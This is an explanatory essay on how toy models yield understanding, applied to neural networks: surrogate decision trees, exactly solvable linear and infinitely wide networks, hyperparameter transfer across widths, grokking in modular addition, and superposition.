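An *embedded* toy model explains the model it simplifies. For example, an astronomer can calculate the earth's orbit as if the sun and the earth were the only bodies in the solar system. This assumption is false, but she can use Newtonian mechanics to add the moon and the other planets and work out how much difference they make. She therefore has a good reason to treat the simple model as approximately true.

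An *autonomous* toy model has no such theory behind it. Examples are Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation and Drăgulescu and Yakovenko's model of incomes. In the income model, two people meet at random and pool all their money, then one gets a random share and the other gets the rest. After many meetings, the distribution of money has the same general shape as income distributions in many real economies. But people don't earn their incomes like this, and modellers have no theory of economic life that they could use to add wages, savings and taxes and calculate the effect of each.

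According to Reutlinger and colleagues, a scientist understands a phenomenon through a model if the model explains the phenomenon and she grasps the model. Her understanding is how-actually if the model gives the actual causes, at least approximately, and how-possibly if it gives only possible causes. They argue that a toy model embedded in a theory provides how-actually understanding when the theory justifies the model's false assumptions in a way that leaves the explanation approximately true. Some autonomous models provide only how-possibly understanding.

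They reach this conclusion by checking whether several defences of false assumptions work for the autonomous models. Ernan McMullin held that scientists make such assumptions for convenience and can remove them later. The astronomer can do this, but the modeller of segregation has no theory to guide her. Michael Strevens holds that scientists can use a false assumption to say that something makes no difference. When a physicist pretends that gas molecules never collide, she conveys that collisions are irrelevant to the law she is explaining. But income and education may well make a difference to segregation, so we can't defend Schelling's decision to leave them out this way without further evidence. Another defence is that the model describes what a city would tend to do if nothing interfered. Somebody would then have to work out what happens when other things do interfere, and again there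 are no laws for combining the causes.

Adding the missing details to a simplified model can make it too hard to grasp. The sociologist Peter Hedström built a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 simulated people, based on demographic data. Reutlinger and colleagues consider it more realistic than Schelling's model but doubt that anyone can grasp it. On their account, nobody can understand unemployment through a model they don't grasp.

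How-possibly understanding is still worth having. Schelling needed only one possible case to refute the idea that segregation requires strongly racist attitudes. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko's model also led to one that fits the income data more closely, in which people keep some of their money out of each exchange.

A toy network that learns modular arithmetic seems closer to Schelling's board than to the astronomer's two bodies, because researchers have no well-confirmed theory of what changes when they add a thousand neurons or replace the sums with ordinary text. If they find that the toy network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles, they have shown that gradient descent can produce such a solution. That refutes the claim that networks can only memorise sums, but it doesn't show that a large language model does arithmetic in the same way.

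Belonging to a theory doesn't help a toy model explain much if the theory is in doubt. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, defends the use of tiny networks to study integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal structure. These networks typically have three to six units, each either on or off, partly because the calculations become unmanageable in larger ones. She argues that researchers can generalise from such examples to larger systems, but acknowledges that others think consciousness requires more complexity than any toy model has. The small networks can show what the theory implies about different arrangements of neurons. But the theory remains controversial, and whether those implications are true of a brain depends on the evidence for it.

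### When the target is another model

The philosopher Andrés Páez argues in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that the usual accounts of idealisation are a poor fit for simple surrogate models, because these models are about other models. A decision tree that imitates a hospital's neural network is about that network, whereas Schelling's model and a more detailed model of Chicago are both about cities.

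McMullin's account fails because nobody simplifies the network for lack of computing power. The hospital can already run the full network. Adding planets to an astronomer's model makes it a better model of the solar system, but adding detail to the tree at best reproduces the network that the engineer wanted to explain.

Strevens's account requires the simple model to pick out the factors that make a difference. Páez objects that the usual methods can produce many surrogates that are equally accurate but use different features. One decision tree might use age and cholesterol, and another might use prescriptions and previous diagnoses. He concludes that resemblance to the network cannot by itself explain a surrogate's value, and that one also has to consider who is using it and what for.

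This argument seems right about surrogates judged only by their outputs. But the network does rely on some features and not others, and researchers can investigate which. If changing only a patient's recorded cholesterol never changes the network's output, a tree that splits on cholesterol is wrong about the network, however accurate it is overall. Having several equally good trees may be a reason to do more experiments rather than to give up on finding the features that matter.

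Páez is mainly interested in non-experts. He discusses a random forest that classifies patients as at high or low risk of diabetes, from which Bastani and colleagues extracted a single decision tree. A patient can see from the tree that lower cholesterol and less smoking together would affect her classification, though she can't change her age. To understand the system, she must grasp how its main inputs affect its output and connect them with things she recognises in the world. Páez requires a surrogate like this tree to match the original model reasonably well, and he requires user tests to show that people can interpret it. A survey he cites found such tests in only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed a result.

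The tree could mislead the patient in two ways. It may misrepresent the forest, and the forest may rely on correlations that have nothing to do with what causes diabetes. If she gives up smoking because of the tree, she could change her classification without changing her risk, or change her risk without changing her classification. Páez accepts that the tree does not supply causal knowledge and regards it as a first step towards finding some. A doctor would therefore also need medical evidence before using the tree to give advice.

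### Networks as toy models of the world

Some philosophers compare the full-scale network itself to a toy model. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) argues that deep networks represent things in the world, but only as highly idealised models do. In a simple linear regression, nearly every term stands for something, such as a person's height or the effect of height on weight. A lattice gas, in which particles hop around a grid, reproduces the large-scale flow of a fluid, but its grid does not correspond to anything in the fluid. Duede thinks deep networks are more like the lattice gas. Their inputs and outputs stand for things, but he finds no good general reason to think their individual weights do.

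One could object that such a network doesn't represent the world at all. A network for detecting skin cancer isn't much like a mole. It works on arrays of numbers from photographs that its builders have resized to 299 by 299 pixels, and it may pick up correlations that no biologist would call causes.

There are two replies to this. One is that a model can represent something without being similar to it, if there is a key for turning facts about the model into true claims about the thing. A photograph with inverted colours looks less like the person it shows than an ordinary one, but anyone who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from it. Schelling's board always becomes segregated, and the key turns this into the weaker claim that cities whose residents have mild preferences about their neighbours are susceptible to segregation. Similarly, if a network relies on uneven pigment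 to classify a mole, the key might turn this into the claim that uneven pigment can indicate cancer.

But finding the key may be as hard as understanding the network. If researchers choose it only after they know which claims are true, almost anything could count as a representation of almost anything else.

The other reply focuses on false assumptions instead of representation. Scientists learn from models that make many false assumptions, so a network can still provide understanding, at least of possibilities, despite its distortions. When a network does mislead scientists, they should find out which distortion was responsible. For example, resizing the photographs may be harmless, but treating related symptoms as independent may cause errors. Looking for the harmful distortion seems more useful than asking whether the network resembles skin. Emily Sullivan's problem of link uncertainty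 remains, though, because scientists still need evidence that connects the network to the disease.

Both replies concern what people can learn about the world from a network. Neither makes it easier to tell whether a decision tree is faithful to the network.

### What 90 per cent agreement means

Suppose a network sorts 1,000 patients into "ill" and "well" and is right about 950 of them. A surrogate tree gives the same answer as the network for 900. We can't tell from these figures whether the tree makes most of the network's mistakes.

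The two models disagree about 100 patients. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one model is right each time they disagree. Let k be the number of these patients whom the network got wrong. The tree corrects the network on those k patients and spoils a correct answer on the other 100 − k, so the number it gets right is

950 + k − (100 − k) = 850 + 2k.

The network made only 50 mistakes, so k can be anything from 0 to 50.

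| Network's mistakes that the tree corrects (k) | Network's mistakes that the tree repeats | Patients the tree gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 850 |
| 25 | 25 | 900 |
| 50 | 0 | 950 |

The tree's accuracy is therefore between 85 and 95 per cent, and it may repeat all of the network's mistakes or none of them. If the disagreements were spread evenly across the patients, k would be 5, and the tree would repeat 45 of the network's mistakes and be right about 860 patients.

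Among trees that agree with the network equally often, the most accurate is the worst guide to the network's mistakes. A doctor who wants a rule for diagnosing patients should prefer the tree that is right about 950 cases, but an inspector who wants to know where the network goes wrong would learn more from the tree that is right about only 850, if she could separate the 50 mistakes it copied from the 100 it added. If researchers report only the surrogate's accuracy, readers can't tell which purpose it serves.

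Jung and colleagues' rules for deciding whether to release defendants before trial show how easy it is to confuse accuracy with fidelity. Páez reports that a checklist using only age and previous failures to appear in court did about as well as random forests that used 64 features, and he treats it as an example of a simple surrogate. But as he describes the method, the researchers fitted the checklist to the court cases rather than to the forests' outputs, so it might describe the forests poorly even if it could replace them.

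Even perfect agreement would not show that two models work the same way. A short program that finds the larger of two numbers and subtracts the smaller from it would agree with the six-weight network on every pair. But the program has no part that corresponds to the network's last weight, so someone who understood only the program could not predict what the network would do if an engineer set that weight to zero.

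Bastani and colleagues write, in a passage Páez quotes, that with a good enough approximation "the interpretable model mirrors the computation performed by the complex model". This is too strong if "computation" means the steps by which the complex model gets its answer. Páez makes the weaker claim that surrogates show which outputs go with which inputs but reveal nothing about the algorithm.

### Grounds for applying an explanation to a larger network

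The most direct reason to apply an explanation of a small network to a large one is that they share a mechanism. If both recognise cats by detecting edges and then combining them into ears, an explanation of how the small one does this also explains how the large one does it, apart from the details.

This assumes that the small network keeps the parts that matter and leaves out or distorts only the rest. The philosopher Collin Rice argues in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way* that the best scientific models usually can't be divided this way, because they distort their subjects as a whole. Linear networks seem to illustrate the problem. Removing the bend from the activation function changes what every neuron does, so it is difficult to find a part of the network that stays unchanged. But a badly distorted model can still be useful. In *Preprint of “Concrete models” paper*, Christopher Pincock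 studies scale models of the waves that landslides cause. He calls such models essentially idealised, and argues that some of them can still reliably support causal explanations.

A more practical difficulty is that researchers can't know that the large network shares the mechanism until they have looked inside it, which is what they hoped to avoid by studying the small one. The small network still helps, because checking for a mechanism is often much easier than discovering it. A network with 10,000 neurons has almost 50 million pairs of neurons. A researcher who doesn't know what to look for might never notice that two particular neurons work together, but if she has learned from a small network what such a pair does, she can search for pairs that do the same.

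Mathematics can sometimes replace a shared mechanism. If theorists can prove that networks approach some simple behaviour as they get larger, and can calculate how far a network of a given size is from it, then the simple case is a guide to the large one, much as the two-body orbit is a guide to the real one. The systems may not need to resemble each other in detail. Duede discusses Batterman and Rice's view that a lattice gas explains how fluids flow because both belong to the same universality class, a group of systems with different parts that behave alike on a large scale. Marc Lange replies that belonging to the same class is itself a kind of similarity. Either way, someone has to show that the two systems belong to the same class.

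The main risk with such limits is that real networks are too far from them. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a network's output differs from the simple formula by at most 1,000 divided by the number of neurons in a layer. With a million neurons in each layer, the difference is at most 0.001. With 1,000 neurons it could be as much as 1, so if the outputs are probabilities, the theorem guarantees nothing. The limit may also remove what the researcher wanted to explain. Even if a theory's predictions were exact, a theory of networks that cannot learn new features would be a poor guide to how a network learns to recognise ears.

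Without a shared mechanism or a theorem, researchers can still treat what they learn from the small network as a hypothesis and test it on the large one. If the small network recognises cats by their ears, they can hide the ears in photographs, or switch off the large network's neurons that seem to detect ears, and check whether it still classifies the photographs as cats. Engineers cannot run such tests on a ship before it is built, so network researchers depend less on similarity laws than they do.

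The researchers can experiment on the large network directly, but there are far too many possible experiments, and the small network suggests which ones are worth doing. A harder problem is that the results may be misleading. When the researchers switch off the neurons they think detect ears, the large network might still recognise cats because other neurons do the same job, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that it never used ears. Or it might fail because the neurons they switched off were needed for something else. Even a clear success on a thousand photographs doesn't show what would happen with other kinds of image, such as drawings of cats or photographs of cats from behind. So the researchers should choose test cases in which the proposed mechanism and its most plausible rivals would produce different answers.

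## Mathematical evidence from networks that can be solved exactly

Theorists have two main ways of making a neural network simple enough to solve. They can make each neuron's output a linear function of its inputs, or let the number of neurons in each layer grow to infinity. They can then calculate how training will go without simulating it, and check how closely ordinary networks match the calculation.

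### Linear networks that learn in steps

A linear network with two layers of weights, y = W₂W₁x, can compute only what a single layer can, but Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that it learns differently. Its output depends on the product of the two weight matrices, so the effect of changing a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other.

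The smallest example has one input, one middle neuron and one output. If the weights are p and q, the network multiplies its input by pq. Suppose the correct output is s times the input. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq) and τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

where τ sets the time scale. If both weights are close to zero, both rates are too, so training starts slowly. Let a stand for pq, the strength of the connection from input to output. By the product rule,

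τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a).

If p and q start out equal, they stay equal, because they follow the same rule. Then p² and q² both equal a, and

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Biologists use the same equation for a population that grows until it runs out of food. Growth is slow while a is small, speeds up as a increases, and slows down again as a approaches s. If a starts at a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

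and a reaches half of s at the time (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). From a starting value of 0.001, this takes 1.04τ if s is 4 and 3.45τ if s is 1.

A larger network learns many such connections at once. Saxe and colleagues split the training data into patterns, each linking a group of inputs to the outputs that tend to go with them. Patterns that account for more of the data have a larger s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights are suitably aligned, each pattern grows independently according to the equation above. In a single-layer network, the equation is instead τ da/dt = s − a, so every pattern reaches half its target at about 0.69τ, whatever its s. The table gives the share of its target that a pattern has reached at different times.

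| Time | Strong pattern (s = 4), two layers | Weak pattern (s = 1), two layers | Either pattern, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 43% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2τ | over 99% | 5% | 86% |
| 3τ | over 99% | 29% | 95% |
| 4τ | over 99% | 75% | 98% |
| 5τ | over 99% | 96% | 99% |

The two-layer network has almost finished learning the strong pattern before it makes much progress on the weak one. Its loss therefore falls quickly, levels off, and falls again. Smaller starting weights make the two drops more distinct. If a starts at one millionth, the halfway points come at 1.90τ and 6.91τ.

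Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used this result to model how children acquire concepts. In a slightly extended version of their example, a network learns about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The pattern that all four share has a strength of 2.65, the difference between animals and plants 1.73, and the differences between canary and salmon and between oak and rose 1 each. Starting from 0.001, the network reaches half of these strengths after 1.49τ, 2.15τ and 3.45τ respectively, so it learns broad distinctions before fine ones, as children generally do. It also makes temporary mistakes. On a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), its answer to whether a salmon can fly rises to almost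 0.4 before falling back to 0. Saxe and colleagues connect such mistakes with the false beliefs that children can hold between stages of development.

### How far the linear solution applies to ordinary networks

Saxe and colleagues also compared their formula with a network that had curved activation functions, trained on 32 items with 1,000 features each, arranged in a tree with five levels. The formula reasonably approximated the strength of each pattern during training, although they warned that this probably depends on the task. It makes sense that the formula works early in training, because a neuron with a gentle curve behaves almost like a linear one when the weights are small. Saxe and colleagues did not expect the formula to stay accurate once the neurons reach the more curved part of their range.

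Linear networks reproduce several other behaviors of ordinary networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists sudden transitions, a strong dependence on the starting weights, and oscillations when the training steps are large. These results show that a network can learn in stages without nonlinear neurons. Some plateaus in the training of a large language model may still have a different cause. The model might stop improving for a while because it hasn't yet learned a step that no linear network could carry out.

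The main limitation of studying linear networks is that none of them can compute a distance, so they cannot show how the six-weight network does it. Theorists have made some progress in extending the mathematics to nonlinear networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), for instance, calculates how modules built from linear networks learn, and uses these modules to study networks whose neurons replace negative sums with zero.

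### Infinitely wide networks

The other approach keeps the bend and adds neurons. Making a network very wide can make it easier to understand, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas more easily than the path of one molecule.

Suppose a network adds up the contributions of n middle neurons, each about 1 or −1 in size, multiplied by random weights. Its builders divide the sum by √n, because otherwise the typical output would grow with the number of neurons. To raise the output by 1, gradient descent can change every weight by 1/√n in the helpful direction, since n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. With 100 neurons, each weight changes by 0.1, but with a million neurons it changes by only 0.001. The wider the network, the closer its weights stay to where they started, and the better a straight-line approximation describes what they do:

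f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σ (∂f₀(x)/∂w)(w − w₀)

Here f₀ is the network before training, w₀ is the starting value of a weight w, and the sum runs over all the weights. The approximation is linear in the weights, but the output can still be a complicated, curved function of the input x.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out what this means for training. For any two inputs x and x′, they defined a number

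K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w)(∂f(x′)/∂w)

which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. In an ordinary network these numbers, which together make up the neural tangent kernel, change as training goes on. Jacot and colleagues proved that in an infinitely wide network they stay fixed, at values that depend only on the two inputs, the depth, the activation function and the size of the starting weights.

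Training is then a linear problem. Suppose there are two training photographs, and the network's errors on them are u and v. If a step on either photograph affects its own output twice as much as the other's, the errors shrink according to

du/dt = −2u − v and dv/dt = −u − 2v.

Adding the equations shows that u + v shrinks as e^(−3t), and subtracting them shows that u − v shrinks as e^(−t). After one unit of time, 5 per cent of the photographs' shared error remains, compared with 37 per cent of the difference between their errors. The calculation is longer with a thousand photographs but works the same way.

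Jacot and colleagues checked how quickly real networks approach this limit. After 200 training steps, the kernel had grown noticeably in a network with 500 neurons per layer but had hardly changed in one with 10,000. They also trained networks on four points on a circle and found that even with 50 neurons per layer, the outputs were distributed much as the theory predicted. On images of handwritten digits, wider networks followed the predicted path of training more closely.

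A larger network can therefore be more intelligible than a smaller one of the same design. Someone who knows the kernel can predict which parts of a task the network will learn first and calculate its final outputs without training it. This is easier at 10,000 neurons per layer than at 100, where the kernel changes during training. The analysis takes considerable mathematical training, and the full calculation can be too large to do mentally, since the kernel for a million photographs has a trillion entries.

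### The objection that infinitely wide networks learn no features

The calculation is easy because hardly anything changes inside the network. Jacot and colleagues noted that as the layers grow wider, each middle neuron's response changes less during training, although the neurons' combined effect on the output remains large. But people generally think networks work well because their middle layers learn useful features, such as detectors for edges or ears. Researchers disagree about how to define feature learning, but according to Simon and colleagues, they all agree that it requires the middle neurons' responses to change. These responses don't change in the limit of infinitely wide layers, and theories based on this limit also tend to overestimate how many examples a network needs.

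This problem comes from one way of taking the limit, not from infinite width itself. Suppose we divide the sum by n instead of √n. If each weight changes by d, the output now changes by n × d × 1/n = d, so raising the output by 1 requires changing every weight by about 1, however many neurons there are. Several groups analysed such limits in 2018 for networks with one middle layer, and others later extended the analysis to deeper networks. Theorists now call the regime "rich" when features change and "lazy" when they stay fixed.

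The same finite network can be in either regime. In an experiment by Chizat and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues repeated, a network with 200 middle neurons learned to imitate one with three. When the experimenters multiplied the network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions used by the smaller network. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved. Someone inspecting the weights could have found the three features in the first case but almost nothing in the second.

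Rich limits model most practical networks better than the lazy limit does, but they are harder to solve because theorists have to follow how a whole population of neurons shifts during training. They can usually do this exactly only for special kinds of data. The lazy limit is still useful, though. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that when engineers adjust a trained language model for a new task, the weights move so little that the straight-line approximation nearly holds.

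### Carrying settings from a small network to a large one

Infinite-width theory has had at least one major practical success. Before training a network, engineers must choose settings such as the size of the training steps. Trying hundreds of combinations on a very large network is too expensive, and combinations that work on a small network often fail on a larger one. Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained image classifiers with between 256 and 8,192 neurons per layer and found that the best step size shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The largest network did very badly or failed to train at all with the smallest network's best step size.

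They explain the remedy with a sum of n random numbers. If each number is 1 or −1, the sum is typically about 10 in size for a hundred numbers and 100 for ten thousand. To bring its typical size to about 1, we must multiply it by a constant c, which is 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. But if we write c as α/√n, the best α is 1 in both cases, so we can find it using only the shorter sum.

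Maximal update parametrisation sets a network's step sizes and starting weights according to its width. In a classifier with three layers of weights and n neurons in each middle layer, the engineer picks one overall step size η, then uses ηn for the first layer of weights, η for the second and η/n for the third. She also makes the starting weights of the last layer smaller than usual. With these rules, every layer keeps learning at a reasonable rate as the network gets wider, so the network's features can still change. With the standard rules, some layers change far too much in a wide network, and reducing the overall step size to prevent this would leave other layers learning almost nothing.

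Yang and colleagues then tuned two well-known language models without trying out any settings on the full-scale networks.

| Full-scale network | Small network used for tuning | Cost of tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 350 million weights | 13 million weights | About the same as training BERT-large once | Test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion weights | 40 million weights | 7% of the cost of training the full network | Validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a re-run with the original settings |

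The BERT result is easier to interpret than the GPT-3 result. When Yang and colleagues copied settings to BERT-large without the new scaling rules, training failed. In the GPT-3 experiment, the new network did better than the re-run on most of the tests they highlighted, and about as well overall as a published GPT-3 model twice its size. Some of the improvement over the re-run may be due to other differences between the two networks. Yang and colleagues discovered too late that the re-run used a different version of attention, the mechanism by which such models relate words to one another. They had also trained the new network with more precise arithmetic to stop it from becoming unstable.

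The method has other limits. Settings that prevent a network from memorising its training data, such as how strongly to penalise large weights, don't carry over well, because the best values also depend on the amount of data. The best size for the starting weights carried over between widths but not reliably between depths. The small network also needs enough neurons per layer, around 256 in these experiments.

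### A similarity law for training

Maximal update parametrisation is probably the closest thing neural networks have to the Reynolds number. In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that supports his research, Jamie Simon compares it to building a small model of a bridge before the real one. If researchers keep certain dimensionless quantities the same at both sizes, they can use a small network to find settings that will suit a large one.

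Like any scale model, the small network resembles the large one only in some respects. An engineer who has tuned a network with 40 million weights can't convert its answers into those of a network with 6.7 billion. Yang and colleagues point out that if she could, the method would be useless, because nobody would need to train the large network. The method works because the best settings stop changing at a fairly small width, while the function the network learns keeps changing as the width grows. Yang and colleagues call this a theoretical puzzle and do not explain it.

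A good match in training settings is therefore not evidence that two networks share circuits. They can have the same best step size even if only the larger one has learned to do long division.

### Learning mechanics

Simon, Jacot and 12 co-authors want to combine results like these into a general theory of training, which they call *learning mechanics*. They hope it will become the physics of neural networks, with mechanistic interpretability, the field that takes trained networks apart to find their circuits, as the biology. They are arguing for a research programme, and much of the theory does not exist yet.

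Some of its results concern networks that people use, including one about how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Suppose the loss depends on one weight w and is shaped like a bowl, L = ½hw², where h measures how steep the sides are. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces w with (1 − ηh)w. If η is 0.1 and h is 19, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so w swings from side to side but shrinks toward zero. If h is 21, each step multiplies w by −1.1, and the swings grow. The boundary is at h = 2/η, which is 20 here.

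Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that if a network uses all its training examples at every step, the curvature usually rises to about this boundary, 2/η, and then stays there. Theorists have since explained why training doesn't fail at that point. The loss of a real network is not a perfect bowl, and the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the curvature again. Simon and colleagues report that calculations based on this idea closely match the path of training in realistic networks. It is less clear why the curvature rises in the first place. Theorists have proved that it does so in deep linear networks, but they have no quantitative explanation for ordinary ones.

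Simon and colleagues also claim that theory helps explain why the best settings carry over between widths, though they concede that it does not fully explain how well this works. The proofs concern networks whose width approaches infinity, whereas engineers train networks far narrower than the number of training examples. Many theorists assume that a practical network roughly approximates an infinite one, much as a weather model's grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this assumption the Discretization Hypothesis and admit that nobody has stated it precisely or proved it. If being finite gave networks some general advantage that they could not get in any other way, the hypothesis would be false, and a theory of infinite networks would leave out part of what makes real ones work.

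They write that the main obstacle to a theory is complexity and not opacity, because researchers can measure every weight at every step. This is mostly a difference in terminology. In Humphreys's sense, a process can be opaque to someone who has all the measurements if she doesn't know which matter. Researchers in learning mechanics try to reduce this kind of opacity by finding a few quantities, such as the curvature, sufficient to predict how training will go.

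Nguyen (2026) is less optimistic about how much theory can predict. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* argues that the regularities found in neural networks usually hold only in closely related cases, unlike the law of gravity, which explains both a falling apple and the moon's orbit. Maximal update parametrisation partly fits this description. It lets researchers reuse a network's settings in one 168 times larger, but Yang and colleagues caution that the settings may not suit different data or a different task.

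Even a complete theory of this kind might explain little about what a particular group of neurons does. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics alone to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, and expect that working up to large language models will take a long time. They also know of no general class of solvable networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights. Theorists have solved some special cases, including networks that learn modular arithmetic, where they can study both the procedure the network learns and how fast it learns.

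## Experiments on small networks that can be fully analysed

A small network can learn to add modulo 113 perfectly. Numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, so 100 plus 20 is 7.

### A network that adds angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on this task. It had a single layer, in which four attention heads combined information about the two numbers and passed it to 512 neurons. The network scored each of the 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score counted as its answer. There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. The network trained on 30 per cent of them and was tested on the rest.

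Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, the frequency. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle. At frequency 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, and combines two positions using the identities

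cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

It then gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

which is 1 if c is right and less than 1 otherwise.

Anyone with a calculator can work out 3 + 5 modulo 7 in this way. At frequency 1, the number 3 has cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, and the number 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The identities give

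cosine of the sum: (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62

sine of the sum: (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78

which is the position of 1 on the circle. The candidates score as follows.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The right answer, 1, has the highest score by a wide margin. With 113 numbers on the circle, however, the nearest wrong answers score 0.9985, only 0.0015 below the right one, so a little noise could reverse the order. Choosing another frequency doesn't help. Because 113 is prime, the numbers fill all 113 places at every frequency, so some wrong answer is always next to the right one.

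But the wrong answers that score almost as high as the right one are different at each frequency. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 and −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two scores nearly cancel when the network adds them. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

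### How they checked the explanation

Nanda and colleagues first looked for traces of the algorithm in the network. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six appeared to any extent in the table that turns numbers into positions, and the later parts of the network used five of those. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Most neurons also fitted the explanation. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula with a single frequency accounted for over 85 per cent of the variation in the neuron's output.

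They then altered the network. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from its scores raised its loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions in which the neurons carry the cosines and sines, the network did worse than if it had assigned equal probability to all 113 answers.

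These experiments are stronger evidence than agreement on outputs, because someone who knows the algorithm can predict what will happen when a researcher changes the network's insides. For example, she could predict which wrong answers would score close to the correct one if frequency 35 were removed. The explanation is still incomplete, because it leaves out 5 per cent of the variation in the scores, and 79 neurons don't fit the simple formula well. The lower loss also suggests that the formula describes a tidier network than the real one.

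The same algorithm appeared in four more networks that started from different random weights. Each used three or four frequencies, and the frequencies differed between networks. A researcher who understood the first network would therefore know how the others add, but not what would happen if she deleted frequency 35 from one of them.

### Why the network suddenly generalises

Early in training, this network got every training example right but did badly on new pairs. Thousands of steps later, it quite suddenly began getting the new pairs right too. Researchers call this grokking. Someone who saw only the ordinary loss curves might think that not much happened in between.

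At many points during training, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network performed with only the five frequencies, and how well it performed on its training examples without them. For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised the examples and did not use the frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, its performance on the training examples depended increasingly on them, although its loss on new pairs stayed flat. The loss on new pairs fell sharply only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, when the network got rid of what it had memorised.

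The cause seems to be weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking the weights during training. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty never grokked. When Nanda and colleagues provided enough training examples, both losses fell together, with no delay.

Because Nanda and colleagues understood the network almost completely, they could see that the sudden improvement was the end of a gradual process, but they could not predict when it would come. Their measures also apply only to small networks on this task, and finding the algorithm took a great deal of work by hand.

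### Storing more features than there is room for

Most neurons in this network dealt with only one frequency, which made the network easier to analyse. In large language models, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so labelling neurons one at a time doesn't work well. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied a possible reason, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

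Their toy network receives a list x of n features, squeezes it into m numbers, and tries to recover the original list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W compresses n numbers into m, its transpose Wᵀ turns the m numbers back into n, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance.

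In the smallest interesting case, the network has to store two features in one number. It could keep the first feature and drop the second, or it could store the difference x₁ − x₂ and recover the features as x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with negative results replaced by zero. (These are the two middle neurons of the six-weight network that computes a distance.) If the features are 0.8 and 0, the network stores 0.8 and recovers both correctly. If they are 0.8 and 0.5, it stores 0.3 and recovers 0.3 and 0, both wrong. Sharing therefore causes errors only when both features are active at once.

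Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active, and suppose that both features are equally important. If the network drops the second feature and always guesses its average, the expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4. If the features share the number, the expected squared error is p²/3. The two errors are equal at p = 4/7, so as features become rarer, the best arrangement switches abruptly at that point from dropping a feature to sharing. Sharing gives four times the error of dropping when both features are always active, but only about a ninth of the error when each is active a tenth of the time.

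Elhage and colleagues found abrupt changes in how small networks store features, and compared them to phase changes like the melting of ice. With five features of varying importance and room for two, the network stored only the two most important ones when features were common. At 80 per cent sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five in a pentagon. Each feature in the pentagon slightly activates its two neighbours, and a small negative constant filters out most of this interference.

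"Toy Models of Superposition" also describes larger networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and reports what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself. The fractions shrank as features became sparser, but they clustered at certain values. Paired features pointing in opposite directions had half a dimension each, those arranged in triangles had two-thirds, and those in pentagons had two-fifths.

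If superposition is common in real networks, it may be one reason switching off neurons can give misleading results, since each neuron would carry parts of several features. But Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspect that some of the neat geometry is peculiar to their model. They chose features that were sparse and much more numerous than the dimensions because they believed real features are like this, so the experiments show what follows if that belief is right.

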